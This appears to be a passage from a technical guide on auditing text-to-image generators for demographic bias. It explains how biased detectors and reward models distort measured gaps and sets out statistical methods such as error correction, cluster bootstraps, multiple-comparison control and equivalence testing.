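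Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the measures have different purposes. A portrait in half-shadow may be attractive but get a low MagFace score because the face is harder to recognize. FID measured how far the generated images were from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of real photographs. Workers who labelled a sample of 1,000 of these photographs for Maluleke and colleagues marked 69% of the faces as white and 4% as Black, so here too FID depends partly on who appears in the images.

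The votes are also limited evidence. Five models make ten possible pairings, with about 46 contests per pairing. Klassert and colleagues collected no personal information, so nobody can check whether different groups of visitors voted differently.

The study compares models rather than demographic groups, but its German prompts include masculine and feminine forms of each occupation, such as "Buchhalter" and "Buchhalterin" for an accountant, and the images are public. An auditor could have people rate those images and compare the ratings for the two forms, although the masculine form can also refer to an accountant of any gender.

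## Testing the measuring models for demographic bias

When an automatic score shows a gap between two groups but human raters see none, the measuring model may be the cause. For any score or detector,

observed gap = true gap + measurement bias

An audit measures only the observed gap, which is the sum of the true gap and the measuring model's bias. An observed gap of 10 points could be a true gap of 10 points scored by an unbiased model, a bias of 10 points with no true gap, or a true gap of 20 points combined with a bias of −10. An observed gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because bias can cancel a real disparity.

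Generating more images reduces random error, but the same measuring model scores every image, so the average settles on the real quality difference plus the model's bias. To separate the two, the auditor needs information from outside the model, such as labels from people or images whose quality is already known.

### Correcting a detector's errors

Sensitivity and false-positive rate describe the errors of a yes-or-no detector. Sensitivity is how often it reports an attribute when the attribute is present, and the false-positive rate is how often it reports the attribute when it is absent.

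Suppose a generator draws the requested person in 90% of the images for both groups, so there is no true gap. The detector's false-positive rate is 5% for both groups, but its sensitivity is 95% for group A and 80% for group B. It will report the person in these shares of the images:

group A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.860

group B: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725

The result is a false gap of 13.5 points. Its margin of error is about 3.5 points with 1,000 images per group and about 0.35 points with 100,000, so a larger sample makes the false gap look even more convincing.

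If the auditor knows the error rates, the correction is simple. Write p for the true rate, q for the observed rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Then

q = ps + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For group A this is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90, and for group B it is 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90, so the false gap disappears. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

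The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If the auditor used the average sensitivity of 87.5% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 98.2% and 81.8%. The gap would grow to 16.4 points, which is worse than not correcting.

The formula also fails when s and f are close together, because it divides any random error in q by the difference between them. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the error becomes five times as large. If the two rates are equal, the detector's answers carry no information, so the formula cannot correct them.

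Correcting a failure rate for classifier error sometimes gives an impossible result. The gender errors that Jin and colleagues reported for INFELM averaged 2.9%. If their classifier wrongly rejected 5% of correct images, the corrected failure rate would be negative. Either the 5% would be wrong for those images, or chance would have lowered the observed rate.

Error rates measured on other people's photographs often cause this problem. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias*, CLIP embeds most well-drawn images of men and women near others of the same gender, but often puts poor-quality images in the wrong gender's cluster. If one group has more poor-quality images, that will probably also lower a detector's sensitivity for that group.

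The error rates are also estimates. If the 80% for group B came from 100 labelled images, its standard error would be 4 points, and a shift of that size would move the corrected rate by about 5 points.

### Scores on matched images

A quality score has no sensitivity or false-positive rate, because there is no right answer to compare it with. An auditor can instead compare the scores of images that ought to score the same. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, the scoring models developers use to evaluate, filter and train image generators.

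The tests covered CLIP, VQAScore and three models trained on human preferences. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, who typed prompts and picked the image they preferred. ImageReward and HPS were trained on annotators' rankings of several images for the same prompt.

The images came from three datasets that group images into matched sets, in which the person's race or gender changes and the rest stays roughly the same. CausalFace contains faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in various occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings. Some images in a set also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details.

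Magid and colleagues scored the images against texts such as "A photo of a {value} person", where the value was an adjective like "honest" or "poor", or "A photo of a/an {occupation}". None of the texts named a race or gender, so the text was the same for every image in a set. They then fitted a regression for each model, dataset and text:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

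They first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the effects were comparable between models.

The last coefficient, β₃, measures effects that race and gender don't explain separately. Suppose white men score 0.2 on average, white women 0.1, Black men 0.1 and Black women −0.3. With white men as the baseline, β₁ and β₂ are both −0.1, which would predict a score of 0 for Black women. Their actual score is 0.3 lower, so β₃ is −0.3, a penalty that an audit of race and gender separately would miss.

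The largest effects were for occupations. Averaged over the models, 27.4 of the 30 texts with the biggest gender differences named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the biggest interaction between race and gender. How striking these counts are depends on what share of all the texts named occupations. The effect was strongest for the plain faces in CausalFace. It was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or a workplace gives the model stronger evidence of the occupation than the person's gender does.

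Magid and colleagues compared the direction of the gender effects with the share of women in each occupation, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The models tended to score men higher for mostly male occupations and women higher for mostly female ones. However, men also scored higher for many mostly female occupations, while women didn't score higher for mostly male ones.

For race, the researchers ranked the images within each matched set, with 1 for the highest score, and averaged the ranks.

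| Scoring model | Typical ranking |
|---|---|
| HPS and ImageReward | White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative words such as "dishonest" |
| VQAScore | White people above Black people for positive words, below them for negative words |
| CLIP | Black people generally last |
| PickScore | Smaller differences in a similar direction |

Ranks show how consistently a model prefers one group, but not by how much. A model that always scored one group slightly higher would produce the same ranking as one that always scored it much higher.

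Image generators made the pictures in these datasets and could have drawn some groups worse than others, which could partly explain why HPS and ImageReward consistently score images of white people higher. But picture quality alone can't explain results that change with the text, such as the same face scoring better for "handyman" and worse for "nurse". Magid and colleagues scored the same CausalFace faces against every text, and the gap between men and women changed direction with the occupation. VQAScore's reversal between positive and negative words is similar evidence of measurement bias.

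This makes the shared text recommended earlier less effective at separating the effect of the demographic term from the effect of the image. Removing "an elderly woman" from the text stops that term from affecting the score, but the model may still match "repairing a bicycle" more closely to some people than to others. Bias-Q has the same weakness. Before using a scene text, an auditor can test for this by scoring equally good images of each group against it.

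### Optimising a biased score

Biased scores can do more harm when developers use them to improve images. Magid and colleagues studied this with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and searches for better starting noise. If G is the generator, p the prompt, ε the noise and R the reward model, ReNO looks for

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

It makes 100 small adjustments to the noise, each intended to raise the score. The experiments used three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α.

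One experiment used prompts that named a demographic group, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts combined two genders with six ethnicities and 35 everyday situations, though some left out the ethnicity or the situation. After optimisation with PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

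The prompts did not ask for nudity, and these images scored higher on PickScore. The unsafe labels came from a classifier, which might flag women more readily than men in the same clothes. The skin measurements make this bias less likely to be the whole explanation.

The other experiment used neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor" but started from noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. To find that noise, the researchers generated reference images with FLUX.1-dev and searched for noise that gave similar images. They then optimised each image and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

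After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people were classified as white. Across all non-white groups, the share was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of white people were mostly still classified as white. More than 39% of the images of women were classified as men after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

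These labels also came from a measuring model. The researchers used CLIP to embed portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. They averaged the embeddings for each of eight groups and gave each generated image the label of the nearest average. Optimisation can change the lighting, style and background as well as the face, and any of these changes could move an image closer to a different average. Human labels for a sample of the images would show how often the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

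The starting images may also have contributed to the shift, because the search had forced the generator to draw people it might rarely draw for that prompt. Almost any change to the noise could then have let it drift back to its usual output. But when Magid and colleagues ran the optimisation to lower the score instead of raising it, most of the non-white images kept their labels. If drift were the only cause, lowering the score should have changed the labels about as often as raising it did. The reward models therefore probably did push the images towards white people, though the exact percentages depend on the classifier.

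The experiments changed the noise and left the generator's weights fixed, so they don't show how much training on the same scores would change a model. They do give an auditor a reason to choose a score carefully. If a developer tuned a generator with HPS, a high HPS score may show only that the tuning worked.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, show that the score used in training can improve when independent measures do not. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to show a more even mix of races for neutral prompts, using CLIP's labels as the reward. As they raised a training setting from 5 to 13, evenness measured with CLIP kept rising, from 0.664 to 0.703, while evenness measured with two models not used in training fell from 0.642 to 0.629 and from 0.773 to 0.759. Each figure comes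 from a single run, so the small falls could be noise, but only the CLIP measure showed further improvement.

*Guidance Matters* reports that common human preference models strongly favour images made with a high guidance scale, an ordinary generation setting. Raising the scale can therefore improve the scores without improving the images.

### The equal-damage test

An auditor who doesn't know how good the images are can still make them worse by a known amount. The equal-damage test degrades every group's images in the same way, for example with the same blur or compression, and checks whether the scores fall equally. For each group, the drop is

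drop = average score of the original images − average score of the damaged images

If blur lowers scores from 70 to 60 for images of young women but only from 70 to 64 for images of elderly women, the metric is less sensitive to damage in images of elderly women. A real defect would then lower their scores only about 60% as much, and an audit would underestimate any disparity against them.

The test can't detect a constant bias against a group. Suppose a metric's score for group g is a_g + b_g × quality. Subtracting the damaged image's score from the original's removes a_g and leaves b_g × the loss in quality. If scores fall from 70 to 60 for one group and from 65 to 55 for the other, the metric passes because both drops are 10, although it may be scoring the second group five points too low. Finding a_g requires images that people have judged equally good.

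*Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* reports a test of this kind on pictures of men and women from four racial groups in ten professions. The researchers made the pictures with Stable Diffusion's inpainting tool, which redraws part of an existing image. They produced a good version and five worse ones by changing the generator's settings: weaker guidance, half as many denoising steps, stronger noise, no final refinement, and a combination of these.

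Four no-reference quality models scored the pictures. In tests using bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, the scores fell significantly for every kind of damage. The size of the fall didn't differ significantly between men and women in any of the 20 comparisons, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.99 across the four models.

The test didn't find a difference between men and women, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment because the test couldn't rule out a large difference. For MUSIQ, one of the four models, the combined damage lowered the average score by 2.46 points, from 72.58 to 70.13. The drops for men and women differed by 0.59 points, about a quarter of the average drop. A rough 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the p-value, extends to about 1.4 points, over half of the average drop.

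It also reported results only for gender, even though the pictures covered four racial groups.

Because the damage came from the generator's settings, it might have been worse in one group's pictures than in another's. The researchers used the quality models to show that the damage was equal, which assumes that those models are fair. If the generator damaged women's faces more and the quality models were less sensitive to damage in women's faces, the two errors could cancel. Damaging finished images with the same software for every group avoids this circularity.

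A metric that barely responds to damage will also pass the bias test, and one that gave every picture 70 would pass perfectly. MUSIQ's average score was almost the same for the combined damage (70.13) as for strong noise alone (70.01), so it may not distinguish bad pictures from very bad ones. Before comparing groups, the auditor should confirm that the score falls steadily as the damage increases.

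The same software setting can also damage some images more visibly than others. A slight blur may erase an elderly woman's wrinkles but leave a young woman's smooth cheek nearly unchanged. People should therefore compare a sample of the damaged images with the originals. It also helps to include damage that is easier to equate, such as blurring the same bicycle wheel in both groups' pictures. For an artifact detector, the auditor could add the same malformed hand to clean images of each group and count how often the detector finds it.

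### Face scores, detectors and judges

Face recognition researchers have been testing quality scores for demographic bias for longer than image generation researchers have. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) compared scores designed for faces with general-purpose image quality scores. The face scores strongly favoured white people of either sex, while the general-purpose ones seemed less biased. But the less racially biased methods also performed worse overall, so the score that appears fairest may be a poor measure of quality.

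Later work suggests that demographic bias depends on what the score measures. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) describes tests by NIST, the US standards institute, across six demographic groups. Several algorithms for judging underexposure, overexposure and whether the mouth is open showed demographic bias. Only certain algorithms showed it when judging resolution and whether the eyes are open.

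*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) is more reassuring. On four datasets, most of its measures showed no substantial differences across four demographic variables. Only average brightness and dynamic range (the spread from dark to light) varied with skin tone. However, two of the datasets included nobody aged 60 to 80, so the evidence on elderly faces is weaker. All of this work used faces from biometric datasets, so an auditor can't assume that the results carry over to generated faces.

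Metrics that measure the distance between sets of images, such as FID, can show a gap between demographic groups even when none of the images is faulty. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) reports FID scores between real photographs of different ethnic groups, all from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection. The photographs were of similar quality and taken in similar environments, but the scores ranged from 12 to 60.

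Classifiers of gender and skin colour also make uneven errors. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP agreed with human annotators less often on light or dark skin (67% to 78%) than on gender (78% to 85%), so they used it only for gender. Guessing between two skin categories could reach 50% agreement or more, so 67% isn't much better than chance. The annotators came from the US and the UK, and their perceptions may also have been biased.

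A classifier with good average accuracy can still fail on one group. Onoda and colleagues tested a newer CLIP-based classifier on 2,500 labelled photographs, 500 from each of five racial categories. Its average accuracy was 76.7%, close to the 80.5% for FairFace, a classifier built for the purpose. But it recognised only 51.6% of the white faces and labelled 212 of the 500 as Latino, while its average on the other four categories was about 83%. If this classifier were used to evaluate a generator that drew white people perfectly, the generator would appear to get them wrong almost half the time.

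FairFace has a different weakness, since it can label only the faces that a face detector finds. Onoda and colleagues replaced two detectors because they missed many faces in portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The replacement still found no face in 4.4% of the original model's images. That share rose to 10.7% after one kind of further training and fell to 1.4% after another. A detector's failure rate can therefore change when the generator does, so auditors should recount missed faces for each version of the generator.

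Vision-language judges need these checks too. Onoda and colleagues asked one, Qwen2.5-VL, yes-or-no questions about each person's apparent race and compared its answers with the labels from CLIP and FairFace. For the original model's images, Cohen's kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.37 to 0.45. Across the original and retrained models, all three labellers agreed on 53% to 80% of the images that FairFace labelled white, Black or Asian, but on 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. An audit of "an Indian woman" could therefore give very different results depending on the judge.

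The question matters as much as the judge. In *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias*, the researchers asked two judges, BLIP and PaliGemma, whether a picture was real or fake and whether the person's limbs were distorted. To measure disparity, they divided the difference between two groups' average answers by the average over all images:

disparity = |p_A − p_B| / p_all

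For gender, PaliGemma had a low disparity on the real-or-fake question and a relatively high one on the limb question, while BLIP had the reverse. Disparities by race were much higher for both models. Since the published check that the pictures were equally damaged covered only gender, some of the racial disparity could reflect real differences in the pictures. The same formula gave a much higher disparity for a quality model trained on faces than for a version trained on general images, which fits the older findings about face scores.

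### Validating on a hand-labelled sample

People need to label some of an audit's images to find out how a measuring model behaves in that audit. The auditor should draw the sample separately for each demographic term and include images that the detector rejected or couldn't process. A random sample of 200 images may contain very few failures, so sampling the detector's yes and no results separately is more efficient.

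In the invented audit, the detector accepted 960 of the 1,000 images for "a young woman" and 700 of the 1,000 for "an elderly woman". Suppose people check the following numbers of images, chosen at random from each category:

| | "a young woman" | "an elderly woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Images the detector accepted | 960 | 700 |
| Correct, among those checked | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Images the detector rejected | 40 | 300 |
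| Correct, among those checked | 20 of 40 | 40 of 100 |
| Estimated term adherence | 96% | 80% |

The estimate for the elderly woman is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.80. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 16, so part of it was measurement bias and the rest is a difference in term adherence as the labellers judged it. The detector's estimated sensitivity is about 98% for young women and 85% for elderly women.

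This method doesn't need the correction formula, because the share of the detector's yes and no answers that are correct can be calculated directly from the labels. Those shares apply only to the set of images they came from. If 97% of the images accepted as showing elderly women do show them, that share would be lower for a generator that produced elderly women less often, even with the same detector.

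The labellers shouldn't see the prompt or the detector's answer. They can answer the same question about every image, such as whether it shows a woman who looks over 60. The earlier advice on image order and rater agreement applies to them too.

Results can depend on who labels the images. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared one annotator's ratings of photorealism with a crowd's, on a scale from 1 to 3. Images of Black people averaged 2.73 from the annotator and 2.60 from the crowd, while images of South Asian people averaged 2.48 and 1.27. The gap between the two groups was 0.25 points according to the annotator and 1.33 according to the crowd. Before using either set of labels to correct a model, an auditor would have to find out why they differ, for instance by having the annotator and the crowd discuss the same images.

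The labelled images used to adjust a model can't also be used to test how well it works. In the same study, a quality classifier trained on 1,350 labelled images had an F1 score, averaged equally over the three quality levels, of 0.49 on one set of test images but 0.39 on the 1,110 images the study was about. Onoda and colleagues chose CLIP's wording using 250 photographs per category and tested it on 500 others.

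Scores such as CLIPScore or MUSIQ need a different check, because people can't give an image a correct score to compare against. Labellers can pick out images of each group that have no visible defects and show the whole scene, matched for framing and style. Any gap between the groups' scores on these images estimates the constant part of the bias. If defect-free images of elderly women score three points lower than those of young women, a three-point gap in the main audit isn't evidence of a quality disparity. If the gap on the defect-free images varies widely from scene to scene, subtracting the average won't correct for it, and the auditor should rely on human ratings for that comparison. The auditor also damages the same images by equal amounts to test whether the score is equally sensitive to damage for each group.

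## Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

After testing the measuring models for bias, the auditor can estimate the gap between two groups and how much chance could have changed it. Most published guidance on this is about comparing language models by giving them all the same questions. The methods also work for swapped prompts if the auditor treats each demographic term as a language model and each scene template as a group of related questions.

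### Definitions of the gap

Let Aₜₛ and Bₜₛ be the scores of two matched images, one for each term, generated from template t and seed s. The paired difference is

dₜₛ = Aₜₛ − Bₜₛ

Averaging over the S seeds gives one difference per template, and averaging those over the T templates gives the average gap:

Dₜ = (1/S) Σ dₜₛ

average gap = (1/T) Σ Dₜ

If a hosted system doesn't accept seeds, the auditor can still subtract one group's average from the other's within each template.

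An average can hide failures. Suppose people rate 100 images of each group from 1 to 5. Every image of the first group gets a 4. In the second group, 30 images get a 5, 60 get a 4 and 10 get a 1. Both groups average 4.0, but one in ten users who ask for the second group gets an image with the lowest rating.

Comparing the share of each group's images that score below a quality threshold reveals the gap between them. With a threshold of 3, the share is 0% for the first group and 10% for the second. The threshold should be meaningful to users, such as the rating below which most people wouldn't use the image. The auditor should choose it before seeing the scores and report results at a second threshold as a check.

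With more than two groups, the worst-group gap is the highest group average minus the lowest. It draws attention to the group with the worst images, but chance inflates it, as explained below.

### 1,000 images or 50 templates

Suppose people rate the realism of all 1,000 images of "a young woman" and all 1,000 images of "an elderly woman" in the invented audit, instead of the smaller sample suggested earlier. The images of young women average 0.12 points higher. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9.

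If the images were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) = 0.040. The 95% interval would be 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.040, or about 0.04 to 0.20. It excludes zero, so the auditor would report a gap.

But the images aren't independent. If the generator draws an elderly woman's hands badly on a bicycle wheel in one image, it will probably do so for all 20 seeds of that template. The auditor can allow for this by treating the 50 template differences as the data. If their standard deviation is 0.60, the standard error is 0.60/√50 = 0.085. The interval is then about −0.05 to 0.29, which includes zero, so the same images no longer show a clear gap.

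Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that also works when templates have different numbers of images. If n is the number of pairs and d̄ is the average difference over all of them,

SE = (1/n) × √[Σₜ Σₛ Σₛ′ (dₜₛ − d̄)(dₜₛ′ − d̄)]

The sum multiplies each pair's deviation by the deviation of every pair from the same template, including itself. If the pairs in a template tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that this kind of correction tripled a language model's standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

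How much the templates matter depends on how similar the paired differences within each one are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pairs per template, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between differences from the same template. If the ICC in the invented audit is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 pairs contain about as much information as 208 independent ones.

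Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared language models on 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The highest correlation it found was 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5.

The same problem affects repeated ratings. If ratings of the same face in the surveys by Rosenberg and colleagues had a correlation of 0.2, the nearly 450 ratings for each ethnicity would provide only as much information as about 118 independent ones.

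### Which scenes the claim covers

The wider interval is right only if the auditor wants to generalise beyond the 50 templates. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, similarly distinguishes a language model's benchmark accuracy, which is its performance on the questions in the test, from its generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider set of similar questions.

With an ICC of 0.2, about 0.30 of the 0.36 variance between the template differences comes from real variation between scenes, and the other 0.06 is the seed noise left after averaging 20 pairs. The uncertainty of a claim about these 50 scenes alone depends only on the seed noise.

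| What the auditor assumes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All images are independent | 0.040 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| The claim covers only these 50 templates | 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| The claim covers similar scenes too | 0.085 | −0.05 to 0.29 |

The auditor could therefore say that images of elderly women were less realistic in these 50 scenes, but not that they would be in other scenes. Most readers want to know about the generator in general, so the last row should usually be the main result. That result also depends on the 50 templates being a reasonable sample of the scenes users ask for. If the auditor chose scenes that seemed likely to cause trouble, no interval will correct for that.

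### How many templates are enough

The number of templates needed to detect a gap δ is

T = (z₁ + z₂)² × variance of the template differences / δ²

For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting the observed gap of 0.12 would take 2.8² × 0.36 / 0.12² = 196 templates. With only 50, the smallest gap the audit would detect 80% of the time is 0.24, twice the observed gap.

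Adding seeds helps much less. Miller's version of the formula separates the variation between questions from the noise in repeated answers, and repetition reduces only the noise. In the invented audit, even an unlimited number of seeds would leave a variance of 0.30 and an interval from about −0.03 to 0.27.

Using fewer seeds per template can therefore save money. With 20 seeds, the audit needs 196 templates and 3,920 images per term. With 5 seeds, the variance rises to 0.54 and the audit needs 294 templates, but only 1,470 images per term. Writing the extra templates takes more work, but for human ratings the saving in images will usually matter more.

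### The cluster bootstrap and mixed-effects models

The cluster bootstrap estimates the gap's uncertainty by resampling whole templates. It draws 50 templates at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the images from each chosen template, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual images instead would make the interval too narrow again. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters.

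Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for measures without a convenient standard error formula, such as the difference in the 10th percentile of ratings.

Both methods need some care when there are few templates. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) cites research that found the usual normal intervals for accuracy could be unreliable with 100 or fewer data points. For the 50 template differences, using the t distribution instead of the normal raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.01, which barely changes the interval. The correction matters more with 10 templates, where the multiplier is 2.26.

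A mixed-effects model estimates the average gap and the different sources of variation together. For the invented audit, it could be

rating = μ + α_g + uₜ + v_gₜ + wₜₛ + r + ε

where μ is the overall average and α_g is the effect of the demographic term, which is what the auditor wants to know. The other terms are random effects. Some templates get higher ratings for everyone (uₜ), some are harder for one group (v_gₜ), some seeds produce better layouts (wₜₛ), and some raters are stricter (r). The rest is noise (ε). If several people rate each image, the model also needs an effect for the image.

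Auditors can easily leave out v_gₜ, the effect that lets the gap vary between templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With an effect for the subject alone, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired test. But neither version lets the difference between two models vary by subject. An auditor who copied that structure, replacing subjects with templates and questions with seeds, would get an interval of about 0.04 to 0.20 and miss the main source of uncertainty.

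Mixed-effects models can handle missing images, but they can't correct the bias that arises if the service refused the requests it would have drawn worst. For yes-or-no results such as term adherence, the auditor can use a generalised linear mixed model, which predicts the probability of a yes. NIST tried these models on language-model tests and found that they often gave more precise estimates than simpler methods, though they rely on more assumptions.

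On a 1-to-5 rating scale, the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model does not assume that the steps are equal. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, used one for ratings of confidence. If an ordinal model and one that assumes equal steps lead to different conclusions, the auditor should report both.

### Many groups and many measures

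An audit with four demographic comparisons and five measures has 20 tests. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests are usually related, which tends to lower this chance but doesn't remove it. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models answering the same questions, and the six comparisons between them produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

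Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the gaps with the k smallest p-values.

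Suppose the four comparisons of realism give these p-values:

| Comparison | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Gender | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Ethnicity | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Age | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The disability and gender gaps are significant under Holm's method, and the ethnicity gap is also significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method is better for the few comparisons behind the audit's main claims, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a wider search for problems to investigate. With both methods, m must count every comparison the auditor ran, so m is 20 for an auditor who tested 20 comparisons and reported only the best four.

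A related problem is that estimates of the worst-group gap can be too high. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. In simulations, all six were too high on average. Random error tends to raise the best group's score and lower the worst group's, which widens the gap between them.

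If six groups had equally good images and each average had an independent standard error of 0.06, the worst-group gap would still average about 0.15. With the 48 combinations of ethnicity, gender, age and disability mentioned earlier, it would average about 0.27. An auditor who added more groups could easily conclude that the generator had become less fair.

Lum and colleagues suggest using the variance between groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling error:

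corrected variance = variance of the group averages − average squared standard error

If six group averages have a variance of 0.0050 and each has a standard error of 0.06, the corrected variance is 0.0050 − 0.0036 = 0.0014. The estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 0.071 to 0.037. (With matched templates, these standard errors should leave out variation that affects every group equally.)

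An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal performance, and the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero, even after the correction above. When they also subtracted the resampling noise, over 99% of the intervals included zero.

The auditor can repeatedly shuffle the demographic labels within each template, keeping each term's 20 images together, and recalculate the worst-group gap each time. This shows how large a gap would arise by chance if the terms made no difference.

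### Claiming that there is no meaningful gap

The interval of −0.05 to 0.29 includes zero, but it also includes gaps that users might notice. "We found no significant gap" would be true but could easily mislead a reader into thinking the groups got equally good images.

To support a claim of equal quality, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests to rule out a gap above the margin and a gap below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margins.

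Suppose the margin is 0.2 points. In the invented audit, the 90% interval is about −0.02 to 0.26, so the test fails. The auditor has not shown that a gap exists or that it is absent, and should report the result as inconclusive.

Now suppose an audit with 196 templates finds the same gap of 0.12. Its 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.20, which excludes zero, and its 90% interval is 0.05 to 0.19, which lies inside the margins. There is a gap, but it is smaller than the one the auditor decided would matter, which the p-value alone would not show.

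The margin, the largest gap the auditor treats as negligible, is a value judgment, and a wide margin makes almost any generator look fair. The auditor can base it on people's ratings of slightly damaged images. If most raters can't see a certain amount of blur, but that blur lowers the average rating by 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is easier to defend than an arbitrary round number. The auditor must choose the margin before calculating the gap.

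Quality Without Usefulness uses a Bayesian alternative based on a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects that the researchers treat as no effect. The method reports how much of the estimated probability falls inside that range. This gives a more gradual answer than pass or fail, but choosing the range requires the same judgment.

### Using the noise floor

A gap can be statistically significant and still be no larger than the effect of a small change in wording. The invented audit uses control swaps to test for this. If adding "punctual" changes the average rating by 0.09 and rewording the templates changes it by 0.05, a gap of 0.12 between young and elderly women is only slightly larger than the effect of an irrelevant adjective.

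The auditor shouldn't subtract the control gap of 0.09 from the demographic gap of 0.12, because the two prompt changes may affect the images in different ways and directions. The control gaps also need intervals. If the interval for "punctual" runs from −0.08 to 0.26, the audit has hardly measured the noise floor.

Two controls give only a rough idea of how large a gap an irrelevant adjective can produce. With an open-weight model and an automatic score, the auditor could use 19 such adjectives. Each needs as many images as the main comparison, because smaller sets produce larger gaps by chance. If age had no more effect than those adjectives, the age gap would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20 gaps.

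The noise floor also limits how small the equivalence margin can be. If harmless adjectives often change ratings by 0.09, two groups whose images differ only as much as those from reworded prompts would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05.

Some papers use the variation between seeds as their noise floor. *FairImagen* (2025) tested debiasing methods with ten random seeds and found that the differences between methods were substantially larger than the variation between seeds. That rules out seed noise as the cause of the differences, but it doesn't show how the results would vary with other scenes or wordings. In the invented audit, the variation between scenes is the larger problem.

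### Judging a fairness intervention

Developers often test a debiasing method by checking whether neutral prompts produce a more even mix of people. *FairGen* (2024) lists three measures: the balance of groups, the CLIP similarity between images and prompts, and BRISQUE for image quality. As described, the last two don't compare groups.

The auditor should compare each group's images before and after the change, using the same templates and seeds. Suppose two methods give these average ratings:

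| | Before | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a young woman" | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.35 |
| "an elderly woman" | 4.00 | 3.95 | 4.20 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Method X has a smaller gap than Method Y, but only because it makes both groups' images worse. Method Y produces better images for both groups, so an auditor who compared only the gaps would choose the wrong method.

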